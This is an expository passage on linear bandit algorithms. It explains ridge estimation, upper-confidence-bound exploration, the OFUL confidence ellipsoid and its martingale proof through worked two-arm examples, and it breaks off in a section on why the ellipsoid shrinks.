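# Upper Confidence Bounds in Linear Bandits and How Misreported Data Break Them

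## What is a linear bandit, and why choose by an upper confidence bound?

A linear bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learning algorithm picks one of several options, receives a noisy reward for that option alone, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over many rounds. The model is called linear because it assumes that each option's average reward is a weighted sum of a short list of numbers that describe the option. The weights are the same for all options, and the algorithm does not know them at the start. Trying one option therefore gives some information about every similar option.

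Linear bandits belong to a wider family called multi-armed bandit problems, named after an imaginary slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a worthier setting. In a trial, several treatments have unknown effects, and doctors must treat each patient in a long series well while still finding out which treatment works. The options are called "arms" in every setting.

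### The protocol and the reward model

News recommendation is a standard example of a linear bandit. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a panel on Yahoo!'s front page that showed each visitor one article in its most prominent position, chosen from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Each visit is a round, and round t goes as follows.

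1. The algorithm observes K arms (the articles now in the pool). Each comes with a feature vector x, a list of d numbers that describes the arm in this round. It can mix facts about the article with facts about the visitor, so the same article may have a different x for the next person.
2. Using the rewards from earlier rounds, the algorithm chooses one arm. Write x_t for its feature vector.
3. It receives a reward r_t, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It gets no information about what the visitor would have done with any other article.

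The missing feedback in step 3 distinguishes a bandit from ordinary prediction. It also makes testing harder, because a log of past visits records clicks only on articles that an earlier system chose to show. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a portion of traffic from May 2009 in which Yahoo! had shown articles at random. They ran each algorithm through the log and kept a visit only when the algorithm picked the article the visitor had seen. On more than 33 million events, their algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer.

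The linear reward model is

r_t = x_tᵀθ* + η_t,

where θ* is the true parameter, a fixed vector of d unknown weights, and η_t is noise. The basic form of LinUCB gives each article its own weight vector, which looks different but fits the same equation: stack all the vectors into one long θ*, and pad each arm's features with zeros everywhere except in its own block.

Given the past and the arm just chosen, the noise must average zero and rarely take extreme values. The usual condition is that η_t is R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation R. Formally, the average of exp(sη_t) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s. Gaussian noise with standard deviation R or less qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays within an interval of length 2R. Clicks qualify with R = 1/2, since a reward of 0 or 1 keeps the noise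 within an interval of length 1.

Regret measures how well an algorithm does. If x_t* is the feature vector of the best arm in round t, the regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ (x_t*ᵀθ* − x_tᵀθ*), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Regret is the total expected reward that a player who knew θ* would have collected, minus the total expected reward of the arms the algorithm chose. It leaves out the noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, points out that no one can control the noise, and that omitting it lowers the variance without changing the expected value. An algorithm that keeps losing a fixed amount per round has regret proportional to T. A good algorithm's regret should at least grow more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round goes to zero.

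### A case with two arms

A very small instance shows most of what can go right or wrong. It has d = 2 and K = 2, and the same two arms are available in every round. Arm 1 has features (1,0) and arm 2 has features (0,1). The true parameter is θ* = (0.5, 0.6), so the mean reward is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. Each choice of arm 1 therefore adds 0.1 to the regret. The noise scale is R = 0.1.

The algorithm is given R but not θ*. It is also given an upper limit S = 1 on the length of θ*, which holds here because the length is √(0.25 + 0.36) ≈ 0.78. The example also uses a penalty λ = 1, explained next, and a failure probability δ = 0.05, which is the chance we accept that the confidence bounds are wrong at some point.

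With these features, a reward from arm 1 carries no information about arm 2. The example is therefore an ordinary two-armed bandit written in linear notation, and all its matrices are diagonal.

### Estimating the parameter

The algorithm estimates θ* by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on long parameter vectors. Before round t it takes the θ that minimises

Σ (r_s − x_sᵀθ)² + λ‖θ‖², summed over the earlier rounds s < t.

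The minimiser has a closed form, θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ r_s x_s, with

V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

The design matrix V_t records which directions of feature space the algorithm has tried and how often, but not the rewards. Plain least squares has no unique solution until the chosen feature vectors span all d dimensions, so the penalty is added to make V_t invertible from the first round. The penalty also shrinks the estimate towards zero. In the two-arm case, after n choices of arm 1 with an average reward of 0.5, the estimate for that arm is 0.5n/(n + 1), which is 0.25 after one choice, 0.33 after two, and close to 0.5 only after many.

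V_t also defines the norms used to measure uncertainty. For a positive definite matrix A, the weighted norm of a vector z is ‖z‖_A = √(zᵀAz), which is its length after A has stretched some directions more than others. The error in the estimate, θ − θ̂_t, is measured in the norm of V_t, which gives more weight to errors along well-tried directions because the data give stronger evidence against them. Feature vectors are measured in the norm of the inverse, ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which is small when the algorithm has often chosen arms like x and large when it has not. Suppose the algorithm has chosen arm 1 three times and arm 2 once. Then V_t is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, and ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} is 1/√4 = 0.5 for arm 1 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for arm 2.

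Li and colleagues interpret these quantities in Bayesian terms. If we give θ* a Gaussian prior and the noise has variance 1, then θ̂_t is the posterior mean, V_t⁻¹ is the posterior covariance, and ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} is the standard deviation of the predicted reward for x.

### Why the best estimate is not enough

The greedy algorithm chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward in every round. In the two-arm case, it can fail immediately. Both estimates start at zero, so suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing arm 1. The reward is near 0.5, which raises arm 1's estimate to about 0.25 while arm 2's stays at zero. The algorithm then keeps choosing arm 1, whose estimate rises further, and never tries arm 2. After 1,000 rounds the regret is about 100.

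Forcing one try of each arm at the start helps only partly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, arm 1's first reward beats arm 2's in about 24 runs out of 100. Nearly all of those runs then stay on arm 1 for good, so they get no new data to correct the estimate for arm 2. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) describe the textbook version, with rewards of 0 and 1 and plain averages, in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. If the better arm first returns 0 and the other returns 1, the better arm is never tried again, because its average stays at 0 and the other's can never fall that low. With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

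Slivkins and colleagues also work out when the trap exists. They define a decoy as an alternative reward function that agrees with the true one on some inferior arm and would make that arm the best. In the two-arm case, θ = (0.5, 0.4) is a decoy because it predicts arm 1's mean reward exactly and makes arm 1 the better choice. An algorithm that only pulls arm 1 cannot distinguish it from θ*. For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, they prove that the greedy algorithm has regret proportional to T for some starting data if a decoy exists, and only logarithmic regret if none does. Linear bandits with fixed arms have decoys in almost all instances.

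The greedy rule can still be a reasonable choice. Exploring gives up some of the current user's expected reward to benefit later users, and a shop cannot make its customers try unreviewed products. When the features vary enough from round to round, as they do with a diverse stream of visitors, greedy choices can measure every direction without deliberate exploration, and Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm then succeeds in the linear model. The probability of getting stuck is always positive when a decoy exists, but it may be very small. To rely on this, however, one would have to know beforehand that the visitors are diverse enough.

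A common fix is to choose an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise choose greedily. With constant ε the regret is again proportional to T, since the algorithm never stops making random choices. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, let ε shrink in proportion to 1/t and obtained logarithmic regret, provided one knows a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. In their simulations this rule almost always performed best when perfectly tuned, but no single setting worked across all their reward distributions, and a bad setting greatly increased the regret. When it explores, the rule also tries clearly bad arms as often as promising ones.

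### Optimism

Choosing by an upper confidence bound directs the exploration to where the data are thin. Each arm gets the score

xᵀθ̂_t + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹},

which is the estimated reward plus a bonus, and the algorithm chooses the arm with the highest score. The radius factor β_t sets how generous the bonus is. It is also the size of the confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ within distance β_t of θ̂_t in the norm of V_t, and the score is the highest reward that any θ in that set would give the arm. Hence the name of the principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty.

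The reason it works takes three inequalities. Suppose the bounds are valid, meaning that for every arm the estimate is within one bonus of the true average reward. Then:

- the best arm's true reward is at most its own score;
- that score is at most the score of the chosen arm, or the algorithm would have chosen differently;
- the score of the chosen arm is at most its true reward plus two bonuses, one for the possible error in the estimate and one for the bonus itself.

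So the regret in round t is at most 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, a bound central to the analysis in Brantley and Kakade's lecture slides, *Linear Bandits*. If the chosen arm's bonus is small, the arm is nearly as good as the best one. If the bonus is large, the regret may be large too, but the choice adds x_t x_tᵀ to the design matrix in a direction that the algorithm had hardly tried. In the Bayesian reading, Li and colleagues note that observing x_t lowers the entropy of the posterior, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about θ*, by ½ ln(1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}). A large possible regret therefore always comes with a large gain in information, and the amount of information to be gained about the d coordinates of θ* is limited.

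The argument needs valid confidence bounds for both the best arm and the chosen arm. If the best arm's score falls below its true reward, the algorithm may stop choosing it and never correct the error, as a greedy algorithm can. If the chosen arm's estimate exceeds its true reward by more than its bonus, the last inequality fails.

In the two-arm case, the upper confidence bound rule differs from the greedy algorithm in the second round. After one choice of arm 1 with a reward of 0.5, arm 1 scores 0.25 + 0.71β_t. Arm 2, with no data, scores 0 + β_t. Arm 2 scores higher whenever β_t exceeds about 0.85, and β_t is always above 1 for these settings.

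### From Lai and Robbins to OFUL

Choosing by an upper confidence bound is older than the linear bandit. Lai and Robbins proved that any rule that does well on all instances of the ordinary bandit problem must, as T grows, choose each inferior arm at least on the order of log T times, and more often when its rewards are harder to tell from the best arm's. They also built rules that reach this minimum. These rules keep a leader, the arm with the highest estimate among those sampled often enough, and consider the other arms in rotation, sampling one only if its upper confidence bound is at least the leader's estimate. Lai's 1987 paper *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* proposed a class of simple rules based on such bounds, which performed well both in simulations of moderate length and as T grows without bound.

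The best-known form of the method is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002. It scores an arm by its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times it has chosen that arm. Its regret is logarithmic after any number of rounds, not just in the limit. The linear bonus has a similar form. In the two-arm case ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} is 1/√(n + 1), so the bonus is β_t/√(n + 1), with β_t in place of √(2 ln t).

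In the same year, *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) extended confidence bounds to linear rewards and reduced the regret from order T^(3/4) to order T^(1/2). LinUCB followed in 2010 with a closed-form bonus and computation that grows linearly with the number of arms.

The formula for LinUCB's bonus assumes that rewards are independent of one another given the feature vectors, but a bandit algorithm chooses its feature vectors based on earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues noted in 2011 that several earlier authors, including Li and colleagues, had missed this. Their algorithm, OFUL (short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit"), follows the same principle as LinUCB but uses a confidence ellipsoid that allows for the dependence and holds in all rounds at once. This ellipsoid is also smaller than earlier valid ones, and it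 cut regret substantially in their simulation.

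## How is the confidence ellipsoid built, and why does it hold when the algorithm picks its own data?

The upper confidence bound rule works only if β_t is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain θ*, but if β_t is too large, the algorithm keeps trying poor arms long after it has enough data to rule them out. OFUL's radius comes from splitting the error of the ridge estimate into two parts and bounding each.

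### Two sources of error

Put r_s = x_sᵀθ* + η_s into the formula for the ridge estimate. The sum of x_s x_sᵀ over the earlier rounds equals V_t − λI, so the error comes out as

θ̂_t − θ* = V_t⁻¹ξ_t − λV_t⁻¹θ*,

where ξ_t = Σ η_s x_s, summed over s < t. The vector ξ_t adds up the feature vectors of the chosen arms, each multiplied by the noise in its reward, so the first term is the error due to noise. The second term is the error due to the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero and would do so even if the rewards had no noise.

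The ellipsoid measures the error in the norm of V_t. For any vector z, the length of V_t⁻¹z in the norm of V_t equals the length of z in the norm of V_t⁻¹. The triangle inequality then gives

‖θ̂_t − θ*‖_{V_t} ≤ ‖ξ_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} + λ‖θ*‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

V_t starts as λI and no choice can decrease its eigenvalues, so they are all at least λ. The norm of θ* under V_t⁻¹ is therefore at most ‖θ*‖/√λ. The penalty term is λ times this norm, so it is at most √λ‖θ*‖ ≤ √λ·S. The radius depends on S only through this bound.

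In the two-arm case, V_t is diagonal with entries 5 and 2 after four choices of arm 1 and one of arm 2. If each reward happened to equal its arm's average, 0.5 or 0.6, the estimate would be (0.4, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.6). The error, measured in the norm of V_t, would be √(5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.48, below the bound √λ·S = 1.

The noise term is the hard one, because the algorithm itself decides which noise values go into ξ_t and with what weights.

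### Why a textbook interval fails

Suppose first that all the feature vectors were fixed before any reward arrived. Then ξ_t would be a sum of independent terms with known weights. With two features and Gaussian noise of standard deviation R, its length in the norm of V_t⁻¹ would be below 2.45R with probability at least 95% in any given round, whether round 10 or round 10,000.

In a bandit the weights depend on earlier rewards, and this biases even a plain average. Suppose an arm's true average reward is 0 and its noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An algorithm tries the arm once and tries it again only if the first reward was +1. Half the time, the record is a single −1. The other half of the time, the first reward is +1 and the second is 0 in expectation, so the two average 0.5 in expectation. The expected average is therefore ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25, which is below the true average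 of 0. Bandit algorithms routinely drop an arm after bad luck and return to it after good luck, so later data dilute the lucky rewards but not the unlucky ones.

A second problem would arise even with fixed feature vectors. The algorithm relies on its bounds in every round, but a 95% interval has 95% coverage only for a single look. If someone recomputes a 95% interval for the mean of Gaussian rewards after every pull, the interval misses the true mean at least once in about 14% of runs by the fifth pull, 19% by the tenth and 37% by the hundredth. With enough pulls, it is certain to miss at some point. A bound that holds in all rounds at once must therefore have a radius that grows.

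Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues faulted three papers for missing the dependence between past and future choices: a 2000 conference paper by Auer, a 2009 paper by Walsh and colleagues on linear regression in reinforcement learning, and the LinUCB paper by Li and colleagues. LinUCB uses a textbook bonus, with a multiplier that stays constant over time. The justification for this multiplier is flawed, but replacing the constant with β_t makes LinUCB's scores valid upper bounds without any other change to the algorithm.

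The correct argument relies on the fact that the algorithm chooses x_s before the noise η_s occurs, whatever rule it uses. Given everything that happened up to that choice, η_s x_s still averages zero, even though x_s depends on earlier data. The running sum of these terms is therefore a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

### The radius

The main theorem in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* bounds ξ_t through this property. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

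‖ξ_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ 2R² log(√(det V_t/λ^d)/δ)

holds in all rounds at once. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call it a self-normalised bound, because the matrix that measures the noise sum consists of the same feature vectors that carry the noise. Adding the penalty term gives the radius factor:

β_t = R√(2 log(√(det V_t/λ^d)/δ)) + √λ·S.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid {θ : ‖θ − θ̂_t‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t} for every t ≥ 1 simultaneously.

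The determinant of V_t is λ^d before any data, and the ratio det V_t/λ^d measures how much the algorithm has learnt. Each choice multiplies det V_t by 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, so the logarithm of √(det V_t/λ^d) is the sum of ½ ln(1 + ‖x_s‖²_{V_s⁻¹}) over the earlier rounds. The terms of this sum also measure the fall in entropy in Li and colleagues' Bayesian reading. The squared noise part of the radius is therefore 2R² times the sum of the information gathered so far and log(1/δ). The radius takes little computation, because the algorithm can update the determinant each round instead of calculating it from scratch.

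The theorem assumes that the reward is linear with the same θ* in every round, that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian given the past, and that R and S are known. The feature vectors can come from any source, as long as the chosen arm's features are fixed before its noise occurs. For example, editors may change the pool of articles, visitors may arrive in any order, and an opponent who has seen all past rewards may pick the options.

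### From the ellipsoid to the score

To find the highest reward that the ellipsoid allows an arm, write a parameter in it as θ = θ̂_t + u, where ‖u‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t. Its predicted reward is xᵀθ̂_t + xᵀu, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the second part:

xᵀu = (V_t^(−1/2)x)ᵀ(V_t^(1/2)u) ≤ ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}‖u‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The choice u = β_t V_t⁻¹x/‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} reaches this limit, so the maximum over the ellipsoid is xᵀθ̂_t + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, the estimate plus the bonus. Reversing the sign of u gives the lower confidence bound.

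For a general reward model, finding the best parameter in a confidence set takes a lot of computation, and the closed form made LinUCB practical by avoiding that search. LinUCB still needs a list of arms short enough to score one by one. OFUL maximises over arms and parameters together, and Dani, Hayes and Kakade showed in 2008 that this joint problem can be NP-hard when the arms fill a large region instead of a list.

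The step also works in reverse. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) note in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, an earlier version of their paper, that the largest value of |xᵀ(θ̂_t − θ*)|/‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} over all nonzero x equals ‖θ̂_t − θ*‖_{V_t}. So θ* lies in the ellipsoid exactly when the bounds hold for every feature vector. With probability 1 − δ, the bounds therefore hold at the same time for the arms the algorithm has tried, the arms it has not tried, and any article an editor adds later.

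### A worked example

Return to the two-arm case with R = 0.1, S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, after four choices of arm 1 and one of arm 2. The determinant of V_t is 5 × 2 = 10, so

β_t = 0.1 × √(2 log(√10/0.05)) + 1 = 0.1 × √(2 × 4.147) + 1 ≈ 0.29 + 1 = 1.29.

The ellipsoid is an ellipse with its axes along the two features. Its half-axes are β_t divided by the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives 1.29/√5 ≈ 0.58 for the first coordinate and 1.29/√2 ≈ 0.91 for the second. These are also the two arms' bonuses. If every observed reward equalled its mean, the estimate would be (0.4, 0.3), so arm 1 would score 0.4 + 0.58 = 0.98 and arm 2 would score 0.3 + 0.91 = 1.21. The algorithm would choose arm 2, which is the better arm and has been tried less often.

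Suppose a third arm appears with features (0.8, 0.6). The algorithm has never played it, but its reward depends on the same two weights, so the earlier data help estimate it. Its squared length in the norm of V_t⁻¹ is 0.64/5 + 0.36/2 = 0.308, and its bonus is 1.29 × √0.308 ≈ 0.71. That is smaller than the bonus of arm 2, even though the algorithm has played arm 2. The new arm's estimated reward is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, so its score is 1.215, slightly above arm 2's 1.211. Its true average reward is 0.76, the highest of the three.

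Separate intervals for the two weights would give a looser bound for the new arm. If the first weight could be off by 0.58 and the second by 0.91 at the same time, the new arm's reward could be off by 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.91 ≈ 1.01. The ellipse excludes this case because weights with both errors would fit the data far worse than weights with only one, so the bound falls to 0.71.

In this example the noise contributes only 0.29 to the radius, while the allowance for the penalty contributes 1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues explain that a larger λ raises the penalty part, while a smaller one raises both the logarithm and the length of x in the norm of V_t⁻¹. With λ = 0.01 and the same five choices, β_t falls to about 0.51 and the half-axes to 0.25 and 0.50. But the smaller λ gives a larger bonus in directions that the algorithm has not yet tried. Before the first round, either arm has a bonus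 of 1.24 under λ = 1 and 3.45 under λ = 0.01.

### The proof

The proof constructs a supermartingale for one fixed direction, averages over all directions, and then applies a stopping-time argument. Rescaling the rewards so that R = 1 shortens the formulas.

**One direction.** Fix a vector u and define

M_t(u) = exp(uᵀξ_t − ½ Σ (uᵀx_s)²), summed over s < t.

M_t(u) is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets in every round that the noise will push in the direction u. Round s multiplies the wealth by exp(η_s·uᵀx_s − ½(uᵀx_s)²). The algorithm chooses x_s before the noise η_s occurs, so uᵀx_s is by then a known number a. The sub-Gaussian condition keeps the average of exp(aη_s) at or below exp(a²/2), so the multiplier averages at most 1, whatever happened earlier and however the algorithm chose x_s. M_t(u) is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average, and its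 mean never exceeds its starting value of 1.

The rest of the proof holds despite the dependence between rounds because it requires only that no round increase the gambler's expected wealth, given the earlier rounds. It doesn't use the distribution of the noise sum, which we couldn't work out without knowing the selection rule.

A fixed u limits the noise sum ξ_t in only one direction. After t rounds, the u that maximizes the exponent makes it equal to half the squared norm of ξ_t, weighted by the inverse of V_t − λI. This is almost the quantity to be bounded, but that u depends on the noise, so it could not have been chosen in advance.

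The way out is to spread the initial stake over all directions at once, in proportion to a bell curve centred at zero with covariance I/λ. Each share still has an average no higher than its starting value, so the total does too. The total has a closed form, because completing the square turns the exponent, including the bell curve's own −½λuᵀu, into

½‖ξ_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} − ½‖u − V_t⁻¹ξ_t‖²_{V_t}.

The second part is another bell curve in u, whose integral is known. The total wealth is

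M_t = √(λ^d/det V_t) · exp(½‖ξ_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}).

The λI from the bell curve combines with the sum of x_s x_sᵀ to form V_t, so the noise sum now appears in the norm that the error split requires. The factor in front is below 1 because the stake was spread across directions, and only part of it lay near the one that turned out best. In the worked example the factor is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, which adds 1.15 to a log(1/δ) of 3.00.

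The claimed bound on ξ_t fails in round t exactly when M_t exceeds 1/δ. Let τ be the first round in which this happens, or infinity if it never does. The noise up to any round determines whether τ has arrived, which makes τ a stopping time. Stopping a nonnegative supermartingale at such a time cannot raise its average above its starting value, which is 1 here. But M_τ exceeds 1/δ whenever τ is finite, so if τ were finite with probability above δ, the average would exceed δ × 1/δ = 1, a contradiction. The probability that the bound fails in any round is therefore at most δ.

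In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues combined existing techniques into a short proof for vectors and applied the result to bandits. Robbins and Siegmund had averaged over a bell curve in 1970 to study when Brownian motion crosses a boundary, and the stopping argument goes back at least to Freedman in 1975.

### Earlier radii, and a shortcut with a condition

Valid ellipsoids for bandits did exist before 2011, but they were much larger. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) had shown that, for t large enough, the error in the norm of V_t is at most

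R·max{√(128·d·log t·log(t²/δ)), (8/3)·log(t²/δ)}.

Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010) had proved a bound for one round at a time. To cover all rounds, one gives round t a failure probability of δ/t² and adds these up, a step known as a union bound. The result is

2κ²R√(log t)·√(d·log t + log(t²/δ)) + √λ·S,

where κ² = 3 + 2 log((L² + λd)/λ) and L is the greatest length of a feature vector. Both radii grow like log t, while the 2011 radius grows like the square root of log t. The stopping argument saves the union bound, and the determinant replaces worst-case quantities by what the algorithm has actually observed.

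The constants matter at least as much as the rates. The table gives the radii after 1,000 rounds of the two-arm case, with each arm chosen 500 times, and the bonus each arm would then have.

| Source of the radius | Radius | Bonus of each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) | 17.2 | 0.77 |
| Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010), all rounds | 16.1 | 0.72 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | 1.43 | 0.064 |

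After 500 tries of each arm, either of the older radii gives bonuses several times as large as the 0.1 difference between the arms' average rewards, so the algorithm would still explore with little regard for its reward estimates. This agrees with the simulations in the 2011 paper, where the new confidence sets improved on Dani and colleagues' algorithm by an order of magnitude.

The paper also offers a simpler radius that needs no determinant. If every feature vector has length at most L, then after n choices it is

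R√(d·log((1 + nL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

The simplified form comes from bounding det V_t. The eigenvalues of V_t add up to at most λd + nL², and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal, so det V_t is at most (λ + nL²/d)^d. The squared noise part of the determinant form, in units of R², is therefore at most d·log(1 + nL²/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ). The simplified form has d·log(1 + nL²/λ) + d·log(1/δ) instead. Its first term is always at least as large as the first term of the bound, and its second is at least as large as the second when d is 2 or more.

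The derivation of the simplified radius fails for d = 1, although the theorem states it for every d. With a single feature of constant length L, the simplified radius equals the determinant form with √δ in place of δ. If δ is set to 5%, the failure probability is therefore guaranteed only to be at most √0.05, or about 22%. Entering δ² instead of δ in the simplified radius fixes this. In two dimensions the simplified radius is valid and only slightly larger than the determinant form, at 1.31 instead of 1.29 in the worked example.

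### Likelihood mixing

Work published in 2025 derives the same ellipsoid in other ways, which tighten it a little and extend it to other kinds of reward. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) compares probability models directly. For a candidate parameter θ, it takes the probability of the observed rewards, averaged over a prior distribution, and divides it by their probability under θ. If θ is the true parameter, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, a 1939 result equivalent to the stopping argument above, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 1/δ is then at most δ. The confidence set contains every θ whose ratio is at most 1/δ.

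By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to keeping θ as long as its posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. With δ = 0.05, θ is excluded only when its density falls below a twentieth of its prior value. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, because it concerns only the randomness in the rewards, but a poor prior makes the set larger. The set is not a Bayesian credible region, since its posterior probability is generally not 1 − δ.

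For a bell-shaped prior centred at zero and Gaussian noise, the test becomes

‖θ − θ̂_t‖²_{V_t} ≤ 2R² log(√(det V_t/λ^d)/δ) + λ‖θ‖².

The same bound holds for sub-Gaussian noise. The set no longer depends on the limit S, because the test for each θ uses that θ's own length instead. The set is unbounded in directions the algorithm has never tried, so without a limit S the algorithm must try every direction once. In the worked example, the set is an ellipse centred on the unpenalised estimate (0.5, 0.6), with half-axes of about 0.34 and 0.68.

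If a limit S is available, λS² can replace the last term. The squared radius is then the sum of the squares of the noise part and the penalty part, whereas the 2011 formula squares their sum. The 2011 squared radius is at most twice as large, and exactly twice when the two parts are equal. In the worked example, β_t falls from 1.29 to 1.04. Both proofs average over a bell curve. The 2011 proof averages over directions of the noise sum and adds the penalty error afterwards, while Kirschner and colleagues average over parameters, which handles the noise and the penalty error in a single step.

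### Confidence sets from forecasting

*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) derives the radius of the confidence set from a forecasting game. In each round, a forecaster sees the chosen feature vector and predicts a probability distribution for the reward. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the density it gave to the actual reward. Because each forecast is made before the reward is seen, the forecaster cannot expect to do better than the true parameter θ*, and the probability that its total loss ever falls more than log(1/δ) below that of θ* is at most δ. Its total loss is usually higher than that of the parameter that fits best in hindsight. The difference is the forecasting regret, which is separate from the regret of the bandit algorithm. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of θ*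 is always within the forecasting regret plus log(1/δ) of the best-fitting parameter's. The confidence set consists of all parameters within that gap.

The proof only has to show that a forecaster with small regret exists, so nobody needs to run one. That forecaster may even use information that no real forecaster has, including θ*. The size of the gap depends on the kind of prediction the forecaster may make. If it must predict with a single parameter in each round, the best regret bounds give a gap of order d(log n)² after n rounds. If it may predict with a mixture of models, the gap is of order d log n, and for linear rewards the construction recovers the 2011 ellipsoid.

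This approach also shows how much the radius grows when past rewards influence the choices. If the feature vectors do not depend on the rewards, the forecaster may see all of them in advance, and its regret no longer grows with n. For linear rewards, Clerico and colleagues then obtain a squared radius of 2R²(d log 3 + 2 log(1/δ)), valid for one n fixed beforehand. When past rewards influence the choices, no forecaster can remove the dependence on log n. They report that their bound for that case matches a lower bound proved by Lattimore in 2023, so only the constants can be improved without further assumptions.

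Likelihood-based confidence sets bring larger gains for rewards such as clicks, where the probability of a click is a curved function of xᵀθ*. Most earlier sets for such models included an extra factor that depends on the flattest part of the curve and can be very large. Likelihood-based sets avoid this factor, but they are generally not ellipsoids, so the bonus no longer has a closed form. A common compromise is to relax the set to an ellipsoid, which is easier to use in the algorithm and its analysis. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) does this with a likelihood-ratio set built from a user's rewards and a second kind of feedback.

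### When the noise itself has a memory

All these sets still need noise that averages zero given the past. Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, consider this assumption unrealistic for many applications. Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends partly on what they browsed recently, so the unexplained part of one reward carries over into the next. In the proof, the gambler can then predict the noise and bet on it, so the wealth may grow on average.

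One can instead assume that the noise's dependence on the past fades. Conditional on everything up to m rounds earlier, the noise has a mean of at most φ_m in absolute value, and φ_m falls as m grows. The proof splits the rounds into m sequences, so that round 1 shares a sequence with rounds m + 1, 2m + 1 and so on. Consecutive rounds in a sequence are m apart, so the earlier argument nearly works. The algorithm must keep the same gap, so in round t it uses the ellipsoid from m rounds earlier and ignores the newest rewards.

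The ellipsoid grows because the terms for the dimension and the failure probability become roughly m times as large, and the squared radius gains a new term, which is 2tφ_m(S + 1) when R = 1. The new term grows in proportion to t, so a fixed m is not enough for long runs. With S = 1 and φ_m = 0.01, it reaches 40 after 1,000 rounds, when the squared noise part of the 2011 radius, in the same units and with two features, is about 18. If φ_m shrinks by a factor of e every ℓ rounds, an m of order ℓ·log T keeps the new term bounded, and the regret guarantee is worse than the usual one by a factor of about ℓ·log T.

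To set m, the algorithm must know T and an upper bound on φ_m. Abélès and colleagues note that estimating such coefficients from data is itself hard, with sharp results only for special cases such as Markov chains. They must also assume that the arms available in each round do not depend on past noise, which the 2011 theorem does not require.

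## Why does the ellipsoid shrink although its radius grows?

The radius factor β_t never falls, because it contains the logarithm of det V_t and every choice raises that determinant. The ellipsoid still shrinks in most directions because β_t limits a distance in the norm of V_t, and as V_t grows, the same step in parameter space counts as a longer distance. Each half-axis has length β_t/√μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of V_t, so it shrinks when √μ grows by a larger factor than β_t. The algorithm's choices determine which eigenvalues grow.

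### What one more observation does

After round t the design matrix becomes V_{t+1} = V_t + x_t x_tᵀ. For any vector z,

zᵀV_{t+1}z = zᵀV_t z + (x_tᵀz)²,

so the norm of z under the design matrix can only rise. Under the inverse it can only fall. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after an update of this kind, gives the exact amount:

‖x‖²_{V_{t+1}⁻¹} = ‖x‖²_{V_t⁻¹} − (xᵀV_t⁻¹x_t)² / (1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}).

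The subtracted term is zero only if xᵀV_t⁻¹x_t = 0, which means that a reward from the chosen arm gives no information about x. This is true of arms 1 and 2 in the two-arm case, where a reward from either gives no information about the other.

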